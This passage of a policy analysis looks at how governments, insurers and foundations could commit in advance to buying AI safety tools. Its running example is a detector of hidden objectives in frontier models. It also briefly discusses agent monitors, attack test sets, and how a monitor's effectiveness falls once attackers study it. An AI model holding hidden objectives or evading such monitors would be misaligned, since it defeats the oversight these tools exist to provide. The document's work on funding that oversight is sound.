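The scheme continued after the end of both Keir Starmer's government and DSIT, the ministry that had made the offer. Five months after Andy Burnham took over, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the Cabinet Office announced the contracts. They came later than planned, but the sum was nearly 50% more than the original £100 million.

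This was a fairly easy test of the commitment. Only about a year passed between the offer and the contracts, and the same party stayed in power. Narayan, who signed the 2025 letter, was still AI minister when the awards came. The government also expects the programme to create more than 450 jobs, so a new prime minister had little reason to cancel it.

AIRR failed a harder test in 2024, when the government changed. The Conservatives had promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for AIRR. Labour shelved both within weeks of taking office, saying that the Conservatives had never provided the money. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in 2025 with £750 million, so the building may not go to waste, but a start-up with a year's cash could have gone bankrupt while waiting.

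An unsigned British promise can apparently survive a change of leader, but a change of party is much more dangerous. The chip contracts may avoid that risk, because the first chips should be running more than a year before August 2029, the deadline for the next general election. But if a developer started building a detector of hidden objectives in January 2027 and took three years, the election would come before the detector was finished.

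### Did the promise bring in investment?

The two larger firms raised a great deal of money while the offer was open:

| Date | The government's promise | The firms' money |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Offer of up to £100 million | |
| Early 2026 | | OLIX raises $220 million; Fractile plans to spend £100 million in Britain over three years |
| May 2026 | | Fractile raises $220 million (£165 million) |
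| June 2026 | Budget rises to £150 million | |
| July 2026 | Burnham becomes prime minister | OLIX raises a nine-figure sum, partly from the state |
| November 2026 | | Fractile raises more than £500 million, partly from the state |
| December 2026 | Contracts for £146.8 million | |

Britain's offer alone is unlikely to explain Fractile's £100 million spending plan, even though the plan came less than three months after the offer and Narayan announced it himself (Pratty, 2026, *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*). A firm would be reckless to spend that much for an uncertain share of £100 million, so Fractile must have expected much larger customers.

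Fractile raised at least £665 million in two later funding rounds. City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI* names Accel and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund among the lead investors in May, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that investors valued the firm at over £5 billion by November. If the three winners share the contracts equally, each will receive about £49 million. That money also has to cover the cost of making the chips, so it is worth less to the firm than the same amount from investors.

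Investors were also backing AI chip makers outside Britain. The American firm Cerebras raised more than $5.5 billion when it went public in May 2026, according to EconoTimes, without needing a promise from the British government. Fractile and OLIX would probably have raised most of their money without Britain's promise. The promise may have affected smaller decisions, such as how much engineering to keep in Britain, but nothing published shows by how much.

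Lumai would be a better case to study, because a contract of this size could matter far more to it than to Fractile. The Hardware Plan's profile of Fractile reports a large funding round, while its profile of Lumai mentions none. Within days of the original announcement, Lumai called the offer "a significant signal of intent" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), but that is only a welcome from a likely bidder. Lumai has also had help from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, which is installing Lumai's processors in a test laboratory, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

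Stronger evidence could appear in 2027. If Lumai raises money against its contract, or orders manufacturing capacity it could not otherwise afford, the contract will have worked as a purchase commitment should. What the losing bidders do would also be evidence, since a firm that carries on with the same plans probably never depended on the promise.

### When the buyer owns part of the supplier

Some of the investment in the table is public money. Sovereign AI, a government programme that includes a £500 million venture fund, took a stake in OLIX in the summer (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it invested in Fractile alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, less than a month before Fractile won its contract. The announcements do not give the size of either stake.

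A buyer that owns part of its supplier has slightly less reason to push its prices down. If the state owned 5% of Fractile, forcing the price down by £10 million would cost the state about £500,000 through its shares, which is a weak deterrent. The shareholding may have a larger effect on how the state judges chips, since the state would gain if it passed a Fractile chip that narrowly missed the benchmark. A rival in which the state holds no shares might object to that.

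This conflict would do more damage with a safety tool than with a chip, because other users can run a chip and see how fast it is. A hospital or a bank could not easily check whether a detector finds hidden objectives, so it would rely on the official verdict. It might well distrust that verdict if the government owned part of the developer.

### A competition for safer AI agents

The government has a second scheme that does include a safety product. In August 2026 it opened the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme with four competitions and a spending ceiling of £100 million. One competition, run with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, covers testing the security and resilience of AI agents. As Salvador (2026) notes in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*, the ceiling applied to the whole life of the scheme,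 and the government did not commit to spending it all on the first four competitions. By December the ceiling had risen to £180 million.

Most of the contracts are small. In an early consultation, reproduced in Stotles' *Request for Information Sovereign AI R&D Procurement*, the government was considering projects of 12 to 24 months and up to £5 million. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* gives the final range as £250,000 to £10 million, with most contracts expected to be worth £1 million to £3 million.

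The first two awards, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), came on 2 December and total £5.1 million, less than 3% of the money available. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to openly available models, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Neither award is for agent security, but the competitions had been open for only three months, so it is too early to call that a failure. A second round was to open on 7 December, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026).

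The government has no published obligation to buy more if a prototype succeeds. The scheme pays firms to develop and test a prototype with a government department, and they keep the intellectual property. Some can be paid upfront. These terms help a young company, but they make the scheme mostly push funding. A less generous arrangement can still give a firm a clearer next step. In a tender for an AI assistant on the government's website, DSIT planned a national rollout if the pilot proved valuable, feasible and deliverable at a series of checkpoints, although that did not guarantee an order either.

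In the worked example, the largest available contract, £10 million (about $13 million), would leave the developer to find the other $7 million of the detector's cost. With a 40% chance of success and a three-year wait, the developer would need to expect about $27 million for a working tool. Without a promised buyer the tool is worth only $10 million, so the developer still should not start. If somebody else had promised $100 million for the finished detector, the same £10 million contract would reduce how confident the developer must be that the promise will be kept, from 73% to about 18%. Push funding would therefore let the developer rely on a much less certain promise, but nobody has made one yet.

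### What carries over from chips to safety tools

An engineer can run the same AI model on two chips and measure how much text each produces per second and per unit of electricity. A sceptical supplier can repeat the test. A specialised chip may be excellent at one task and poor at another (OLIX is designing a family of chips for different parts of a model's work), so the buyer has to choose which models to run and how many users to simulate. Once the buyer and supplier agree on those choices, they have little room to disagree about the result.

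The agent competition is worded less precisely. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for an "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated risk management approach" that would help security chiefs decide whether to use a particular agent. Entrants may instead propose monitoring and controls to reduce the risk. This is a sensible brief for research, because the NCSC may not yet know which approach will work. It would be nearly useless as the standard in a purchase contract, because a buyer that wanted to save money could always find the evidence insufficient.

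A narrower product would be easier to specify. The government could promise to buy an agent monitor that blocks 95% of a secret set of attacks, stops fewer than 1% of legitimate actions and adds less than a second of delay. The NCSC could write the attacks and run the test. Unlike a chip's speed, the score would fall once attackers had studied the monitor, so the NCSC would need new attacks every year. The developer would have to trust the NCSC to keep the attacks about as difficult.

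Safety hardware could follow the chip scheme more closely. The Hardware Plan includes £18 million for research on hardware security, including memory protection. British researchers have already developed CHERI, a processor design that uses memory protection to prevent whole classes of software attack. Engineers could test a chip of this kind, or a device that restricts what a data centre can run, for speed and resistance to known attacks. The government is paying for the security research but has not promised to buy the resulting hardware, even though it has just shown with inference chips that it can do both.

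Other parts of the chip scheme would suit almost any tool. Its budget is tied to a real project, and it has three suppliers, so it could continue if one failed. ARIA's laboratory can test products outside the ministry that pays for them, though no published document makes it the official judge of the chips. The government will run the chips itself, but whoever promised to buy the detector would still need frontier AI companies to allow it to be used on their models.

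### How far ahead a British department can promise

Parliament votes money to departments one year at a time, but the Treasury plans further ahead through spending reviews. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets to March 2029 and capital budgets to March 2030. Chips and most research count as capital, while a yearly software subscription usually counts as day-to-day spending. The budget for detector licences would therefore usually end a year before the budget for chips.

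Departments tend to plan contracts that end when these budgets do. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) gave notice of a planned £250 million contract running from March 2026 to 31 March 2030. Such notices are not binding, and DSIT was still consulting suppliers in February 2026 (*AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, 2026).

A department needs the Treasury's consent to commit large sums beyond the planned years, and it can get that consent, at least for a budget. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026) gives a figure of up to £1 billion for buying large quantum computers after 2030. Eleven firms will share £140 million in the first phase, which includes independent test sites. But their results will only "shape plans" for the larger purchase, so none has an order yet.

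A signed British contract is in some ways firmer than an American one. British courts do not read a right to terminate for convenience into a contract that lacks one, and Britain has no close equivalent of the Antideficiency Act. But the government's standard terms often include such a right, commonly with 90 days' notice, so a developer would have to negotiate it away.

The courts have long treated assurances and commercial contracts differently. During the First World War, British officials assured a Swedish shipping company that its ship, the *Amphitrite*, could leave port if it carried approved goods, but later refused to let it leave. In 1921 a judge held that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract, but not by an assurance of this kind on matters of state. Narayan's 2025 letter was much closer to the assurance, while an order for chips is plainly commercial.

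Procurement law makes it harder to adjust the contract if research runs late or changes direction. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department that wants to change a contract substantially must usually hold a new competition, unless an exception applies. Extending a contract by more than a tenth of its length counts as substantial, so a five-year contract can be extended by only about six months before it reaches that threshold. A new test for the detector could also count if it materially changed what the government was buying. The contract should therefore specify from the start how the adjudicator will choose new test models, because applying an existing rule is much less likely to require a new competition than amending it.

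Britain funds its longest promises outside departmental budgets. The contract for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station guarantees its developer, the French company EDF, a price for 35 years of electricity, but pays nothing until the plant generates power. The other party is a government-owned company, and the money comes from a statutory levy on electricity suppliers, so the payments do not depend on a spending review. The contract also compensates investors if a later government closes the plant for political reasons.

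EDF's board approved the investment in July 2016. Within hours Theresa May's new government announced a review, and it did not sign until September. Since then EDF has spent tens of billions of pounds under six prime ministers without selling any electricity from the plant. A levy on frontier AI companies could in principle pay for safety tools in the same way, but it would need an Act of Parliament, and the companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

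## Would insurers buy safety tools years ahead?

An insurer that covers harm from AI has a reason to buy tools that prevent some of that harm, because it would pay fewer claims, and it doesn't need a minister or legislature to approve the spending. But insurers mostly sell one-year policies, so their customers could leave before a tool that takes three years to develop, such as a detector of hidden objectives, is ready.

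### What a tool is worth to an insurer

The simplest gain is fewer claims. If a monitor stops an AI agent from paying a fraudster, the insurer has nothing to settle.

A tool can also help an insurer set prices. Suppose half of its customers run agents that cause $1 million of claims a year each, and half run agents that cause $3 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone about $2 million. A rival with a good test can offer the safer customers $1.5 million, leaving the first insurer with customers who each pay $2 million and cost $3 million in claims. Such a test is worth most to an insurer whose rivals don't have it, so insurers might well pay for exclusive use. An exclusive test would do less for safety than one anyone could use.

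A detector of hidden objectives is a more awkward purchase for a liability insurer because it can produce evidence against the insurer's customers. The insurer pays when a customer is legally responsible for harm, and a company that found a hidden objective and released the model anyway would be easier to sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. It also warns that where courts compare a firm with normal practice in its industry, a dominant insurer may prefer to keep industry standards low. These incentives are weaker under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

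### Why one insurer would not pay alone

The agent monitor is the simpler example because it raises fewer legal difficulties. Suppose insurers together pay $1 billion a year for harm caused by AI agents, a new monitor would prevent a fifth of it, and the monitor's developer needs a promise of $100 million. This would be an excellent deal for the insurers as a group, since they would save $200 million a year and recover the cost in six months.

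An insurer with 10% of the market saves only $20 million a year, so it would need five years to recover the $100 million. It is unlikely to keep the full saving that long, because once the monitor is in use, rivals can see that the insurer's customers have become safer and offer them lower premiums at the next renewal. The insurer must then cut its own premiums to keep them. If competition passes the whole saving to customers after the first year, the insurer recovers only $20 million of the $100 million it spent.

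If every insurer paid in proportion to its market share, this one would pay $10 million and still save $20 million in the first year. But it would do better to let the others pay and get the same saving for nothing. If enough insurers think this way, nobody orders the monitor. Insurers that pay could restrict it to their own customers, but that would protect fewer people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the same problem and cites evidence, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

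### AI insurance at the end of 2026

Many general insurers are trying to cover less AI harm. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, 2026). Most insurers' policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

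An insurer that excludes a loss saves nothing by preventing it, so each new exclusion removes a possible buyer of safety tools.

Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers better insurance terms for agents that do well against it. AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy based on the standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk.

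Armilla sells AI liability insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In January 2026 it raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation, and each policy includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system (Armilla AI, 2026). Established firms are also adding products. Cowbell launched a policy for small businesses' AI agents in November (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026), and CFC followed Beazley in writing explicit AI cover into an existing policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

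The market for AI-specific insurance still seems small. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought any. Her company aims to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, but the other reports of spreading exclusions support her.

None of these insurers' announcements includes a promise to buy a tool from an outside developer. AIUC and Armilla test AI systems as part of selling insurance. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents itself, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor therefore seems more likely to compete with developers of independent monitors than to buy from them.

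Insurers also have little data on which to base a large order. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Without an estimate of what AI agents will cost it, an insurer can't work out how much a monitor would save.

The limits on these policies matter even more for the detector. If a frontier model with a hidden objective caused $1 billion of harm, an insurer with a single $25 million policy would save at most $25 million by preventing it. Based on conversations with insurers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a few would sell frontier AI companies catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a steep 6–10% of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. If the law allowed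 it, the largest companies would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

### When insurers create demand without buying

An insurer can help the developer of a safety tool without ordering the tool. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who paid for improvements such as new roofs to get better insurance terms. Cyber insurers go further when they refuse to cover firms that lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

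The size of the premium limits how much demand a discount can create. Technology firms typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit to insure against professional mistakes. At 3%, a $25 million policy costs $750,000 a year, and a 20% discount is worth $150,000. That could help to sell a cheap agent monitor, but it would cover only 15% of the bill for a detector that costs $1 million a year to run for each customer.

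A requirement is stronger than a discount, but an insurer can drop it at the next renewal if customers start leaving for less demanding rivals. The requirement also doesn't guarantee sales for any particular developer, since customers can choose any product that satisfies it.

In the investment condition, discounts and requirements raise M, the tool's value without the promised buyer. The developer then needs less confidence in another buyer's promise before it invests, but it still needs such a promise unless M reaches about $76 million.

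Car insurance is the closest example of insurers paying for a safety tool. Some American insurers supply a device or app that monitors how a customer drives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study which found that drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than others, and then became 30% safer still. An insurer can keep much of this benefit because the driving data help it price its own policies. But it can also buy the technology ready-made, so the example is weak evidence on whether insurers would order tools years ahead.

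A developer would also need to trust whoever decides whether its tool meets an insurer's requirement. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if agents they had certified caused harm. This defence is reasonable, but weaker if the other insurers backing AIUC's policies bear most of the losses.

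### When insurers paid together

Insurers have sometimes paid for shared safety work rather than leaving the bill to others. In 1959, three trade associations whose members sold about 80% of American car insurance founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers have funded ever since. It crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and carmakers improve their designs partly because buyers look at the ratings.

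An insurer that stopped contributing would still benefit from safer cars. Members seem to keep contributing because the institute costs them very little, at tens of millions of dollars a year for an industry that collects more than $300 billion in premiums. A sister organisation also pools their claims data, which helps them compare the risks of different car models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this kind of cooperation as the exception among insurers.

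Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, started in Chicago in 1894 with money from associations of fire insurers. Their national body later took over the support. Within about two decades, the fees that manufacturers paid for tests covered the costs. Fire insurers of the period set many of their premiums jointly, so a member that stopped paying could not easily use the savings to undercut the rest. (Competition law is stricter about such agreements today.)

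In the nuclear industry, policyholders pay for safety work. American plant operators founded a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, in 1973. They founded a second, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and the two merged in 1997. NEIL inspects plants and requires operators to belong to the industry's own safety institute.

Operators have strong reasons to stay in NEIL. Regulators require about $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site with a large reactor, and few other insurers could provide it. NEIL returns surplus money to its members, but after a very large loss it can charge them extra premiums of up to ten times the annual amount, so every operator has a stake in the others' safety.

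A separate pool of ordinary insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, covers liability to the public. It employs nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on what they find during inspections.

These bodies lasted because contributing was cheap or leaving was difficult. But they paid for tests and inspections a year at a time, and none is known for promising to buy a product that did not yet exist. AI insurers could more easily fund testing this way than fund a $100 million purchase. For example, they could jointly pay an independent adjudicator to build test models and use them to check detectors.

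### How insurers do on the four tests

Enforceability is the criterion on which an insurer does best. Its promise would be an ordinary commercial contract, so it wouldn't have to wait for an appropriation, and it couldn't terminate for convenience unless the developer had agreed to that.

If the insurer fails, the developer may not be paid in full, because American and British insolvency rules generally put policyholders ahead of ordinary suppliers. Regulators make insurers hold enough capital to survive a bad year, and a $100 million debt to a developer would use up some of it. A large general insurer could absorb that, but a start-up that has raised $15 million could not. A developer should therefore ask a small insurer to put the money in escrow.

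The other three tests depend more on the kind of insurer:

| Insurer | Budget horizon | Temptation to back out | Developer trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general insurer | Long reserves, but AI premiums come in a year at a time | High, because it can stop covering AI at the next renewal | A strong name, but no known record of such orders |
| AI specialist | Short, as it relies on investors and on other insurers' continued backing | Lower while AI is its whole business | Knows the technology, but has little money and a short history |
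| Mutual that companies must join | Long, if the law that requires membership lasts | Low, because it keeps most of the savings | Potentially high, but no such mutual exists for AI |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends something close to a compulsory mutual. A law would require each of the few frontier AI companies to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban captive insurers. The companies could set up a mutual to provide the cover. If they failed to, the government would force insurers to form a pool.

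If such a mutual covered the whole hypothetical market described earlier, a $100 million purchase would save it $200 million a year, and no rival could take its customers. Premium discounts would also give companies a reason to buy an expensive detector. If a $2 billion policy cost 10% of its limit, each company would pay $200 million a year, and a 20% discount would save it $40 million.

The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which could benefit from any law that expands AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a mutual with four or five members spreads risk much less than one covering dozens of reactors.

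### The government as insurer

An earlier proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), deals with disasters too large for any private insurer. It would make the government the insurer and require companies to join if they train models above a certain computing threshold. Companies would pay a fee for each training run that rises with the estimated risk, and the government would use some of the revenue to match what they spend on safety research.

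To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the companies' own, on how likely various disasters are. Each expert would also predict the others' answers, and would earn more for giving answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest would earn the most by being honest too. A company would still have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore the answers from that company's experts when calculating its fee.

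The matching formula favours projects that several companies support. A project that receives contributions c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If four companies each give $1 million, the government adds $12 million, so the project gets $16 million. If one company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The most public money would therefore go to detectors and other tools that many companies could use. This is sensible because each company would prefer its rivals to pay for these tools.

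The main weakness of both mechanisms is that they depend on the companies acting independently, and there are only a few companies. They could agree to understate the risks in the survey, which would lower one another's fees, or to support one another's favourite projects. A company that secretly split its $4 million among four front organisations would collect $12 million of public money. Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers, and accepts that both mechanisms need more testing. Even honest experts could be badly wrong about disasters that have never happened.

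For a tool developer, the scheme would be push funding. It could pay for much of the research behind a detector, but nobody would have to buy the result, and the amount of funding would depend on what the companies chose to support each year. The fees could back a purchase commitment if the law put part of them in a dedicated fund and required the government to pay a fixed price for any tool that passed an independent test. Without such a provision, a future legislature could spend the fees on something else.

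## Can philanthropic funders bind themselves to pay?

A foundation can promise money for 2030 without depending on elections or annual appropriations, and it can give up its right to back out, which American officials rarely can. A developer's main doubts would be about what exactly the foundation has signed and whether it will still have the money.

Philanthropic funders may also want tools that few others would buy. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he argues that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case but no majority support among voters and no clear market. A detector of hidden objectives fits that description fairly well. The $100 million it needs is also modest by the standards of pull funding.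 The director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, a group that designs such schemes, writes in a Center for Global Development post that the group never tried to raise money for broad-spectrum antiviral drugs because $3.5 billion seemed too much to ask.

### Where the $37–100 billion comes from

The centre's post on pull funding says the AI boom could bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. Another post in the same series, CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, credits the estimate to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calls her method "napkin math".

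Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money at the company valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders owned roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion.
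- Anthropic's employees had perhaps $60 billion for charity, including shares that the company adds to match their gifts.

That makes $370 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of it each year, they will spend $37 billion a year. Annual spending would get close to $100 billion only if both companies' valuations doubled and the donors spent 15% a year.

The spending rate is the least certain part. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich says that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1%, the $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion. That is probably too low, since Ransohoff counts only money its owners have already earmarked for charity. In the same discussion, Berger thought 10% was not a crazy assumption but that outcomes could vary much more than a single figure suggests. Hughes-Smith (2026),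 in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not "bet the farm" on the numbers, given the record of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their fortunes.

Still, funding the detector does not depend on the estimate being right, because even $3.7 billion a year is 37 times the amount promised in the worked example. It matters more whether any of these donors will sign a binding commitment to pay.

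### What the donors have committed so far

The OpenAI Foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which means preparing society for the problems AI may cause. Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation gave no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly towards the $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*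 (2026). So it seems to be keeping its short-term promise, but at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to meet the full commitment.

Coefficient Giving has a much longer record, having directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's donors would add. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a spend-down rate, at which a fortune eventually runs out. That makes them more willing to spend now, but a developer due to be paid in the 2030s would want its payment set aside.

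The money from Anthropic's listing is the least settled. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has no announced timetable for giving them away.
- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company will add up to three for each one given. Many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.
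- The co-founders' 80% pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. They may have to hold their shares for up to a year, and they have not decided whom to pay or when.

The Public Benefit Fund is not an obvious buyer of safety tools. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety and interpretability research has commercial value and so stays inside the company. Its example of what the fund might do is to help workers who lose out to AI.

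### What a developer could take to court

Anthropic's share prospectus describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. People use the word "pledge" for promises of very different strength:

| Form of promise | Example | What the tool developer can claim if the funder withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Announced intention | The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Nothing |
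| Pledge to a named charity | A signed promise to a college | Nothing, though the charity may be able to sue |
| Purchase contract | An order for licences of any detector that passes a test | Damages, if the funder still has money |
| Contract with money in escrow | The same order, with $100 million held by a bank | The $100 million, once the tool passes |

American courts normally enforce a promise only if each side gives something in return, so promised gifts are hard to enforce. The best-known attempt to get around this rule is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927). Mary Yates Johnston had pledged $5,000 to the college, payable after her death, for a fund in her name to educate future ministers. She paid $1,000 early and later withdrew the pledge. When she died, the college sued her estate for the rest. New York's highest court ruled for the college. Judge Benjamin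 Cardozo reasoned that the college had implicitly agreed to maintain a memorial to her when it accepted the $1,000, so she had received something in return.

This reasoning was strained, and later lawyers proposed a simpler rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a charitable pledge as binding even if the charity cannot prove it acted on the promise. Iowa's supreme court adopted that rule in 1974. But in 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than enter the money in its budget.

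The special rule protects charities, so it does little for a tool developer, which is usually a business and would have to rely on ordinary contract law. Suppose a foundation publicly offers $100 million for a working detector and withdraws the offer in year two. Under the usual American rule, a funder cannot withdraw once somebody has begun the work it asked for, but preparing to do that work does not count as beginning it. The foundation could argue that it asked for a finished detector and that two years of research were preparation. A court might still award the developer the money it had spent, but probably not its lost profit.

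The developer can avoid the argument by getting the foundation to sign a contract before the research starts. The Gates Foundation did this when it put its share of the vaccine money into a signed grant agreement. A foundation's contract also binds its later directors and contains no right to terminate for convenience unless the developer agrees to one.

### Money that has to wait

American tax law requires a private foundation, which is usually funded by one donor or family, to distribute about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Promised money counts toward this requirement only when the foundation pays it.

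An exception called a set-aside lets a foundation count money for a specific project immediately and pay it within five years, usually with advance approval from the tax authority. The foundation has to show that the project will go better if it pays later, which is easy to argue for a purchase commitment. It also has to show that it will pay the money, which is harder when the detector has a 60% chance of failing. Five years would cover developing the detector but only the first two years of licences. A set-aside is also just an entry in the foundation's accounts, so it gives the developer no claim on the money.

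A large foundation with $2 billion invested must distribute about $100 million a year. It can do that through ordinary grants while keeping another $100 million invested to pay for the tools later. This requirement is more inconvenient for a foundation created only to hold the $100 million, which would have to give about $14 million to other causes over three years, ignoring investment returns.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the 5% rule does not apply to it. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation. At its 2025 valuation, it would then have to distribute more than $8 billion a year. Its staff would be under pressure to make grants quickly, and a promise to pay in three years would not help them meet the target.

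Many Anthropic employees are likely to use donor-advised funds instead. The donor gives shares to a charity that manages such funds, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can sit there for decades. Reich calls them a scandal for this reason, but it is an advantage for a purchase commitment, since the money has to wait for the tool anyway. However, the charity legally controls the money and the donor can only advise, so a developer would need the charity's signature as well as the donor's.

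### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety researchers have already seen a major funder fail. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and the executives of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed more than $160 million for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems.

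In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX and found that billions of dollars were missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The people running FTX's bankruptcy then asked recipients to return money. American law lets them recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, even from recipients who knew nothing about the fraud. Effective Ventures, the parent of several charities linked to the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI honest, decided to return the $1.25 million it had received because it thought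 the money belonged to FTX's customers.

The seller of a finished product would be safer than these charities were, because the law generally lets someone keep a payment if they gave fair value for it in good faith. A developer that had received an advance for a half-built detector would have a weaker defence. A developer that had delivered but not been paid would have to claim alongside the other creditors.

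The Future Fund had no large endowment of its own, so even if its staff meant every promise they made, they could keep those promises only while the exchange stayed solvent. *AI safety prizes* sensibly recommends, in a footnote, setting up any large prize in a reputable vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy. A developer should also check where the vehicle's money comes from, because cash that a solvent donor handed over years ago is much safer than a promise of regular transfers from a company the donor still runs.

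### Promises backed by AI shares

As with FTX, most of the new donors' wealth is in one company each. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic is dishonest as FTX was, but share prices can fall without any fraud.

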